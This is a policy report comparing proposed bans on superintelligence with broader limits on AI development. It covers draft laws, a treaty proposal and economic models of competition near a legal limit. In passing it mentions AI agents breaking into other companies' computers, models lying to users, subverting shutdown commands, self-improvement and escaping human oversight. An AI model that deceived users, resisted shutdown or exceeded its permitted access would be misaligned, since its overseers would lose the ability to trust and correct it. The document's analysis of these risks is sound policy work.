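# Would a ban on superintelligence alone let companies race to its edge?

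## The two proposals and the two claims about them

A superintelligence-only ban is a proposed law that would prohibit the development of superintelligence but would not restrict less capable AI. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that legislators in the United States and Britain now have bills that seek to ban it. The older, rival proposal is a training pause, which would halt the training of all models above a stated size or capability, whatever their purpose. People on both sides mostly fear that humans will lose control of machines smarter than they are, but they disagree about where AI development should stop.

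### Models, compute and limits

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the model does well on example data. A narrow model does one task or works in one field, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. Campaigners often call such systems tool AI. A general-purpose model, like the models behind ChatGPT, learns from broad data, much of it text from the internet, and can do many unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter or writing software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far from the frontier now.

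Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write it in powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Compute is attractive to lawmakers because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because engineers can estimate it before a training run starts, when they cannot reliably predict the model's capability. It is still only a proxy for capability, because a better algorithm produces a more capable model with the same number of operations.

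The dispute depends on the distinction between two levels. The legal limit is the level of capability or training compute at which a prohibition begins, and a legislature chooses it. The danger point is the capability level at which a system could cause irreversible catastrophe, and nobody knows where it is. Headroom is the development that stays legal between today's frontier and the legal limit. If a legislature deliberately sets the limit below the lowest plausible danger point, the safety margin is the distance between the two.

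Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's frontier is at 40 on a capability scale, superintelligence begins at 100, and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120. A ban on superintelligence alone would then leave companies 60 points of headroom, and the danger point would have a two-in-three chance of falling within it. A legislature that wanted a safety margin would have to set the limit below 60. A limit of 55 would leave 15 points of headroom, and a pause at today's frontier would leave none. No one can supply the real figures, but each position in the dispute amounts to a guess about them.

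### The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". The letter asked them not to train any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It made headlines but, according to The Decoder, had no effect on the pace of the industry.

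In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a different demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a wide consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement sets no end date for the ban and doesn't specify who decides whether a consensus exists.

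The demand follows a short preamble, which is also the source of the definition of superintelligence given at the start of this section. The preamble opens with the hope that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then contrasts those tools with the superintelligence that many leading companies say they want to build in the coming decade. It lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

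The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. They do not all read the Statement the same way. One signatory, the blogger thezvi, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it is not a pause but a request not to build anything that might plausibly be a superintelligence. If superintelligence is as far off as the Statement's loudest opponents believe, the post argues, any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further, saying that the Statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

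The definition of superintelligence also varies. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), FLI's own press release, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement uses "essentially all". The difference looks like a slip, but it would matter a good deal in a statute. A system could outperform everyone at most tasks well before it did so at nearly all of them, so the press release's wording would lower the legal limit and leave companies less headroom.

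ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Its *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent AI as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A legal limit based on this definition would sit roughly at the point where systems become dangerous, with no safety margin, and a regulator would have to find that point to enforce the law.

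### The case against stopping late

The critics' claim, set out as premises, runs like this:

1. A superintelligence-only ban leaves everything below the legal limit legal.
2. Companies gain by approaching the limit.
3. Nobody knows where the danger point is.
4. So companies may pass the limit before anyone notices, or cause a catastrophe before they reach it.

The first premise is true by definition. The second and third are empirical claims, and either could be false or only partly true. The conclusion combines two different failures. One is overshoot, which means passing a limit before anyone has measured that a system has reached it. The other is a catastrophe that happens even though every company obeys the law, because the danger point lay inside the headroom. Better tests for superintelligence would reduce the risk of overshoot, but even a perfect test would not prevent the second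 failure.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, wants to stop AI now. He titled a recent essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). He compares the situation to a runaway train heading for a cliff. Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who once supervised him, describes a bank of fog that may hide a cliff. Krueger concludes that the cliff, if there is one, could be anywhere, so only a train already going very slowly could stop in time.

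He gives several reasons for thinking that the uncertainty will persist. AI performance has followed smooth trends on particular tests, but those tests do not measure what people most need to know, and a new learning algorithm could break the trend. No one has a full list of dangerous abilities either. You can be sure of losing to a far better chess player without being able to say how. He adds that stopping would take time. The US government would have to decide to stop, reach a deal with China and bring in everyone else. Meanwhile, the companies would be getting richer and the stock of AI chips would be growing.

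Some researchers would rather wait, because more advanced models could help them with safety research. Krueger replies that waiting works only if someone knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous, stops before reaching it, and makes sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime. He doubts that any of these conditions will be met.

Krueger does not name the Statement in this argument, but it applies to a ban on superintelligence alone, because such a ban would let companies keep building more capable systems without knowing where the danger begins. Evitable's declared aim is to end the race to superintelligence, and Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and considers ending the production of advanced AI chips the most robust method. His worry is about general systems,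 and he thinks a system trained only to play chess or Go is probably safe however well it plays. Ending the production of advanced chips would eventually hamper narrow systems too, though.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues mostly from incentives, whereas Krueger argues mostly from our ignorance of where the danger begins. By human level, Dickens means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be worth so much that companies would lobby hard against any halt. It would also speed up AI research, so one person in a garage might do work that once took a team of PhDs, and inspectors would struggle to find it. A developer considering whether to stop would have to weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain chance of disaster, and Dickens does not expect anyone in that position to judge the risk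 soberly. He adds that AI able to replace human labour could change society so much that earlier plans would no longer fit.

But he also says that the public already dislikes AI, and that if AI starts to take people's jobs, anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money.

Dickens argues against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause. Superintelligence lies beyond that level, so most of his reasons apply more strongly to a plan that waits for it. One reason needs adjusting. He compares the difficulty of winning a pause now with that of winning one later, but a superintelligence-only ban passed today would already be law when the big money arrived. Companies would have to get it repealed or evade it, which is harder than blocking a bill but still far from impossible. Hidden research would be just as hard to find.

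### The case for the narrow target

The defenders' claim has the same shape:

1. A training pause stops the training of general-purpose models above its threshold, whatever people want them for.
2. Medicine and science need that training.
3. A superintelligence-only ban does not stop it.
4. So the ban keeps benefits that a pause would give up.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, says the proposed prohibition is "not about AI in general", which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices that would prohibit superintelligent AI while letting other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. Miotti rejects merely slowing the industry down, because it would still end up building superintelligence. Defence and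 competitiveness are reasons to allow AI development short of superintelligence, but critics expect the same motives to drive companies and governments towards that limit.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, emphasizes medicine and safety. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025, he complained that people in Congress see only a choice between more AI and less. He distinguishes between aggressively building controllable tools, such as AlphaFold for drug discovery and self-driving cars that could prevent more than a million road deaths a year, and racing to superintelligence. He argued that proper rules would noticeably slow only the second, and that waiting 20 years for superintelligence would be fine.

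Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports Tegmark's rough test for what counts as a tool, which is based on three properties: intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. AI with one or two of them is a controllable tool, while AI with all three could replace people altogether. The test works well for AlphaFold but badly for the newest frontier models. In Democracy Now!'s July 2026 interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers, Tegmark described cutting-edge AI as systems that pursue their own goals in the world. Such a system has a fair amount of all three properties without being superintelligent. It would stay legal under a superintelligence-only ban, though it is hard to call it a tool in Tegmark's sense.

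Tegmark's own preferred law would probably restrict a race to the edge of superintelligence. He told the podcast that a statute need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to show independent experts that a system meets safety standards, with light requirements for translation software and heavy ones for the most powerful systems. By July 2026 he also wanted a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI without human help. In 2024, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he promised an inspiring future with tool AI if nobody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. Because all these limits would apply below superintelligence, his position supports the claim that society can have the benefits without the race, but gives little support to the claim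 that a ban starting at superintelligence is enough.

The second premise looks like the weakest of the four. Its defenders most often cite AlphaFold and self-driving software, but these are narrow systems, and a pause aimed at giant general-purpose models need not have affected them. To support the premise, defenders would have to point to treatments or discoveries that depend on training new and larger general-purpose models.

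### The same headroom

Both claims are about AI development below the limit. A company that trains a stronger general-purpose model to help chemists find drugs also gets the model's other capabilities. Allowing this development therefore keeps the benefits available and also permits the race. The two claims can both be true, and evidence for one does not count against the other. They could also both be false, if narrow models are enough for medicine and companies have their own reasons to stay well below the limit.

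Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who argued against Tegmark in the podcast debate, imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expects such a system by about 2030 and thinks it need not be dangerous. He fears that a statute against superintelligence would ban it by accident, because nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough. Krueger, who thinks such a ban would leave companies far too much room, would presumably consider the same system dangerously close to superintelligence.

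Lawmakers could try to divide the headroom by restricting precursors, which are capabilities, resources or research aims that a law controls because they lead towards superintelligence. Tegmark's red line on recursive self-improvement is one such restriction. Each restriction moves a law away from a superintelligence-only ban and gives up some of what that ban's defenders wanted to protect. In Ball's example, a restriction would forbid at least part of what makes the system useful.

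No superintelligence-only ban has ever been in force. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, still urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The evidence on both claims is therefore indirect. It comes from legal texts, economic models, laboratory games, the history of arms control, company behaviour, capability measurements, incident reports, an inventory of medical and scientific AI, and a reconstruction of what the 2023 pause would have stopped.

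## What the draft laws and treaties would leave legal

Legal texts are the most direct evidence of how much headroom a ban would leave, because anyone can check where a text starts to prohibit something. They show what people who want to stop superintelligence would make illegal when they have to spell it out, but they can't show how companies would behave.

Four imaginary projects make the texts easier to compare:

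- A company trains a larger successor to today's best general-purpose model.
- An AI laboratory builds an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, and lets it take over the laboratory's AI research.
- A university trains a new model to predict protein structures.
- A hospital group fine-tunes a frontier model for medicine, which means training the finished model a little further on medical data.

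Critics of a ban on superintelligence alone worry that it would still let companies build more capable successors to today's models and AI agents that do research. Defenders of such a ban want to keep AI models for protein research and medicine legal.

### The Statement on its own

Read literally, FLI's 2025 Statement allows all four projects. The successor could be far better than anything that exists and would stay legal until it met the Statement's definition of superintelligence. The research agent would stay legal too, even if it produced a superintelligence a year later. The Statement does not restrict chips, training compute or lines of research.

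A ban on "developing" superintelligence might cover only the training run that produces a superintelligent system, or it might cover the whole research programme that aims at one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that many AI laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. On the wider reading, those laboratories are arguably developing superintelligence already, and their next model would be part of the offence. But a company could easily evade a ban that depends on declared aims by deleting the word "superintelligence" from its website and describing the same training run as work on a better coding assistant.

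It is also unclear whether the limit applies to one model or to many copies working together. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Tegmark said that a "massive cluster of AIs" smarter than all of humanity combined "would certainly count". If he is right, a company could cross the limit by running enough copies of a legal model, without training a new one.

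A court enforcing a ban would have to answer these questions, which a petition can leave open. Most attempts at an enforceable text restrict AI well below the level of superintelligence.

### A permanent ban with a pause attached

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set rules for safe development.

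The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar in early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The physicist and FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2025) had already written in *Keep the Future Human* that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude were on a par with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. A court that took the early wording literally might therefore have applied it to chatbots already on sale for twenty dollars a month.

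As introduced, the bill defunes its target as a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This threshold, like the one in FLI's press release, is lower than the Statement's, and the sponsors' summary does not specify which humans a system has to beat. A model might outdo the average adult in most domains years before it outdid the best specialist in each. The definition also covers any system capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, which would include one that was mediocre at most things but could design and release a pandemic pathogen.

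Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The research agent is the system these rules would most clearly prohibit.

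These rules might reach systems that already exist. The bill's own sponsors claim, in the release that Orlando Advocate reprints, that today's models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If displaying one precursor characteristic is enough to make a system illegal, and today's frontier models display several, the bill leaves no room for general-purpose models.

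A department would probably apply the rules less bluntly in practice. The 3 September announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, put systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" under the ban itself. Under the later summary, the department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training the ability out of it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

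The pause is easier to interpret, although its effect depends on which systems count as advanced. Tom's Guide mentions "certain technical requirements". Suppose the requirement were 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ (both estimates from Scher and colleagues), would fall below it. Companies could then keep looking for better algorithms and train more capable models below the threshold throughout the pause. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets its threshold for an advanced system ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

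Once the department had written its rules, a licensing system would replace the pause. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill therefore leaves it to the department to decide how close companies could get to the permanent ban. The department could refuse every larger successor, or approve them one after another up to the ban. Dickens's worry about lobbying applies here, since a company that wanted to go further could win over a regulator instead of having to get a law repealed.

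Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs". The protein model would probably remain legal, unless it was large enough to count as advanced or gave real help with weapons design. The medical fine-tune is a harder case, because its status depends on whether a little extra training turns an existing frontier model into a new advanced system.

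The bill was still in committee in the autumn, according to Tom's Guide. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies support it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

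### Outlawing the approach

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare machines with people.

This definition, like the one in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has no safety margin. The draft gets its margin from precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and "accelerants".

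Compute is the only resource it names, and it sets no limit on how much can be used for training. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers of AI computing power, which would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. This would let the government know about a large training run in advance, but would not make one illegal.

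The skills are cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions that developers must take against any "material improvement" in these skills, including filtering training data and ensuring that fine-tuning does not reward the skills. Developers would also have to watch for other abilities that carry over to these skills, as skill at writing software carries over to breaking into it.

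Automated AI research is the one thing that would speed up AI development, and the draft bans it outright. The ban applies when an AI system shapes the agenda or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under the draft's section on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count as human control, but the section on automated research has no such wording. A laboratory could therefore try to keep its research agent by having an employee click "approve" twenty times a day. A judge might well decide that this was not approval, but the drafters could easily have settled the point in the text.

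A person would commit the main offence by intentionally developing a superintelligence or by acting with reckless disregard to the risk of doing so. The recklessness offence is what would constrain the larger successor. Suppose a company trains it to be a better programmer, and it also gets better at hacking:

1. An expert evaluator would call the gain in hacking meaningful, so it counts as a material improvement in a precursor skill.
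2. The court then presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing, or helping to develop, a superintelligence.
3. The company is guilty if it failed to give that risk due consideration, or if it went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.
4. If the company had ignored the prescribed precautions, and this had contributed to the risk, the court would treat it as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

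The prosecution would not have to prove that anybody wanted a superintelligence, so removing the word from its website would not protect a company. The court must consider any further precautions the company took that were meant to prevent a superintelligence, but not work on making one safe. Individuals could go to prison for life, companies could pay up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover, and the court would normally order the destruction of the model.

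Unlike a limit on a scale, this design restricts improvement in four particular skills, wherever the developer starts. A small company far behind the frontier could be in trouble for making its weak model much better at hacking, although the draft requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk. A frontier company could make its model as good as it liked at mathematics or translation, provided the progress did not spill over into the four skills, as it often would with general-purpose models.

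The protein model looks safe, because it only predicts shapes and does not act independently. A medical fine-tune that summarises patient records should be safe too. One that plans and runs its own drug chemistry may not be, because the knowledge needed to make medicines overlaps with that needed to make poisons. The draft rules out defending against a charge of intentional development by arguing that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind". A laboratory that deliberately improved a model's ability to design dangerous compounds could therefore not defend itself by saying that it hoped to cure patients.

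The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule, if a precursor skill reached or approached a level that threatened national security. The Home Secretary could renew the order, but the power would be useful only if someone measured the skill in time.

The offences apply only to activity in the United Kingdom, so an American company could carry on as before unless it did a substantial part of the work in Britain. The bill is not law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the web page that presents the text, says that supportive lawmakers will soon introduce it in Parliament, but the introduced version may well differ. The draft still has errors, such as a penalty clause that refers to section 13(7) when the offence is in section 13(9).

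### A ceiling below the frontier

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. They quote the Statement's demand and describe an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that could put such a prohibition into practice. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

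The ceiling is below the frontier of 2025 and further below today's. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow, and gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. In this report's terms, the agreement has negative headroom and a deliberate safety margin. Scher and colleagues justify the margin by citing the same ignorance that Krueger emphasises, and add that setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous.

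The proposed limits are so low partly to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because such a system could reach superintelligence quickly. On this view, a limit at superintelligence itself would come too late, even if everybody could recognise it.

They acknowledge that better algorithms and data would shrink the safety margin while the treaty's thresholds stayed the same. The agreement would therefore also stop research on better training algorithms and other research that leads towards superintelligence, along with research that would undermine verification. The parties could also change the thresholds later.

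Verification would rely on monitoring chips. The agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000. At half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the outright ban. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore do some training without the required approval but could hardly reach the banned scale, though better algorithms could make training at that scale unnecessary.

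The larger successor would be illegal, and the research restrictions would stop the agent. The university could train its protein model freely below 10²² FLOP and with approval up to 10²⁴. Above that, it would need an exemption for application-specific AI, because the compute limits apply to any kind of training data. Whether the medical fine-tune would be legal depends largely on whether the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total. If it does, every fine-tune of a frontier model would be over the ceiling before it started.

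Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead, though existing models could stay in use. The agreement remains a research proposal, and they admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

Aguirre would stop at a similar point but with a wider mix of rules. He would close the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top humans, a combination that would arrive before superintelligence. (Tegmark's test for tool AI uses the same three properties.) He proposes hard caps on compute, strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, and requirements that get stricter as risk rises. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone could develop them. Since Aguirre thinks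 superhuman general AI is inherently uncontrollable, he presumably expects nobody to get permission for it.

Aguirre would cap the compute used to run AI as well as the compute used to train it. A training cap alone would not limit Tegmark's cluster, in which a company runs a vast number of copies of a permitted model, or runs them very fast. A cap on running AI would limit both the number of copies and their speed. It would also limit harmless uses that need a lot of compute, such as screening millions of molecules with a narrow model, unless the rules exempted them.

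Aguirre's proposal would also give developers of limited and controllable systems a safe harbour, meaning protection from the strict liability that more dangerous systems would carry. The protein model should easily qualify. A medical model that only advises a doctor probably would too, but one that diagnosed and treated patients on its own would have a weaker claim. Companies would have a financial reason to keep their products narrow or supervised even where the law allowed more. But strict liability deters less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, which may be why Aguirre does not rely on it alone. His proposal is an essay, and no legislature has adopted it.

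### The four projects under each text

| Text | Larger successor | Agent that automates AI research | Protein-structure model | Medical fine-tune of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Legal until it is a superintelligence | Legal, on a literal reading | Legal | Legal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Paused at first, then subject to approval; precursor rules may forbid it | Illegal | Probably legal | Unclear; depends on whether it counts as a new advanced system |
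| ControlAI's UK draft | Legal only if precautions prevent reckless gains in precursor skills | Illegal unless a person approves each stage | Almost certainly legal | Legal for record-keeping; doubtful for autonomous drug chemistry |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Illegal | Illegal | Legal below 10²² FLOP, with approval up to 10²⁴ | Depends on whether the original training counts |
| Aguirre's proposal | Legal only within the compute caps, with stronger guarantees as risk rises | Effectively illegal if it matches top humans | Legal, with light oversight | Legal, with more oversight if it acts alone |

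Only the Statement would ban superintelligence and nothing else. The critics' first premise, that a ban would leave everything below the limit legal, is true of the Statement but false of every detailed draft, so it is not a valid objection to the Sanders–Casar bill or the MIRI agreement. But the drafts still support the critics' underlying point, because their drafters all want to prevent superintelligence and each decided to restrict something that comes earlier.

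The table gives less support to the defenders' claim. The protein model is legal under almost every proposal listed, even an agreement stricter than the 2023 letter, so a ban doesn't have to start at superintelligence to spare narrow models.

The medical fine-tune is a better test, and the table somewhat understates what a hospital could lose. Under most of the drafts, a hospital could probably go on fine-tuning the frontier models of 2026. But it would lose the chance to fine-tune a much better model in 2030, because even a law with generous medical exemptions would have stopped companies from training one.

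Safety margins and precursor rules reduce what stays legal in different ways. A low compute ceiling would block a general-purpose model that was good at medicine and bad at hacking, because the ceiling applies regardless of what a model can do. Precursor rules would allow that model, if anyone can build it. But they cover only the abilities they list, and as Krueger says, nobody has a full list of dangerous ones. The British draft lets the Home Secretary add new abilities with Parliament's approval, though someone would have to notice the danger first.

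### Banning something nobody can define

Ball objects that a legislature can't ban superintelligence because it can't define it. The objection has some merit. Aguirre, who favours a ban, makes much the same complaint about the phrase "human-level AI", which leaves open which humans and which capabilities it refers to. The Sanders–Casar definition raises both questions. The British draft avoids them but raises the question of how to prove that a system can defeat the army and the police, since the surest test would be to let it try.

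A law can be enforced before anyone builds a superintelligence. Under the British draft, a prosecutor could charge a company with automating its AI research. Under the MIRI agreement, an inspector could count chips. Tegmark's safety standards would put the burden of proof on companies. In each case, superintelligence is the reason for the law, but a more practical rule determines what people may do.

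The reply works only because the enforceable rule starts below superintelligence, so a legislature that relies on that rule is no longer banning superintelligence alone.

Some of the lower limits are vague too. Under the British draft, an improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful, and experts disagree. Under the American bill, a department would have to decide how much deception amounts to a capacity to deceive. A limit on training compute is the exception, but a fixed number gradually stops tracking danger, while a limit that tracks danger leaves companies unsure where it is. That uncertainty matters more when the penalty is prison. ControlAI's draft softens this with a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution, which would help a company that had taken the prescribed precautions and still got an unexpected result.

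The Statement would probably allow Ball's imagined system, which has largely solved mathematics, because such a system need not outperform everyone at essentially all tasks. The MIRI agreement would forbid it if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the American and British bills would restrict it if it did AI research in place of people. These restrictions would be deliberate, whereas Ball fears that a statute would ban such a system by accident.

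## Economic models of competition under a legal limit

Critics of a ban on superintelligence alone expect companies to develop AI right up to the legal limit. Economists can use formal models to test whether self-interest would lead companies to do so. They specify what each competitor gains, risks and knows, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. A model can't prove that real companies resemble the ones in it, but it can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

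### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" *e*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

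Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions.

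More information increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, full enmity and μ increased to 2, their formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

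The race in this model is for a single prize. If that prize is a superintelligence, an effective ban removes both the prize and the reason to skimp on safety. The model alone therefore doesn't support the critics, who must also assume that each step towards the limit earns back its cost even though the last step is banned.

### When fear of disaster is enough

Companies might also stop early because they fear the danger point. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) worked out when a similar fear would keep countries from emitting too much. In his model, each country chooses how much to cut its emissions. Every country benefits from these cuts, but each additional cut is more expensive for the country that makes it. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country suffers a large extra loss.

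In Barrett's example, 20 countries know they must cut 600 units between them, or 30 each, to avert a catastrophe. Without that threat, each would cut just one. If 19 countries do their share and the last does not, catastrophe is certain and the last country suffers with the rest, so it does its share if the loss is at least 421. It is also an equilibrium for no country to do its share, because none can avert the catastrophe alone. A treaty can steer countries to the better equilibrium, and Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement.

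This no longer holds when the threshold is uncertain, because a country that cuts one unit less keeps the whole saving and only slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would hit every country. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, Barrett calculates that self-interested countries would rule out catastrophe only if each stood to lose at least 8,703. That looks too high. Cutting the last unit costs a country a net 29.5 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one twentieth, so on Barrett's own payoffs a loss of 590 should be enough. For a range of 450 to 750, the same calculation gives 10,950, which is much closer to Barrett's 13,323. If the countries could decide jointly, a loss of 153 each would justify removing the risk entirely.

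His main result therefore still holds when the uncertainty is wide, as it is for AI. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no such difference. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports the same contrast in its experiments.

Even when countries know the threshold, they do just enough to avoid it, so they end up right beside it. A legal limit would work in much the same way. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine, programmed to set off a catastrophe at a specified level of greenhouse gases, would solve the collective action problem. A heavy penalty at a clear legal limit is a milder version of that machine, because it makes a loss certain at a known point. But companies would stop right at the limit the legislature set, and the danger point could be lower.

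### Two firms and a shared disaster

In Barrett's model, countries add to a common total, but the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most capable system. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume this in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would end the profits of both. The risk comes from advancing the frontier, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology, so a firm that is catching up adds none.

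A firm whose rival has stopped keeps advancing until the percentage gain in profit from a little more capability no longer exceeds the chance that this step causes disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if firms see at once when a rival stops, the leader gets at least as far as a firm whose rival never advanced beyond its starting capability, and no further than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop.

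Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include a legal limit, but the effect of adding one is fairly easy to infer. A limit above the upper bound would change nothing, because both firms would already have stopped. If the limit were below the lower bound, both firms should advance all the way to the limit. Nobody has measured the profits and risks that a legislature would need to know to determine which case applies.

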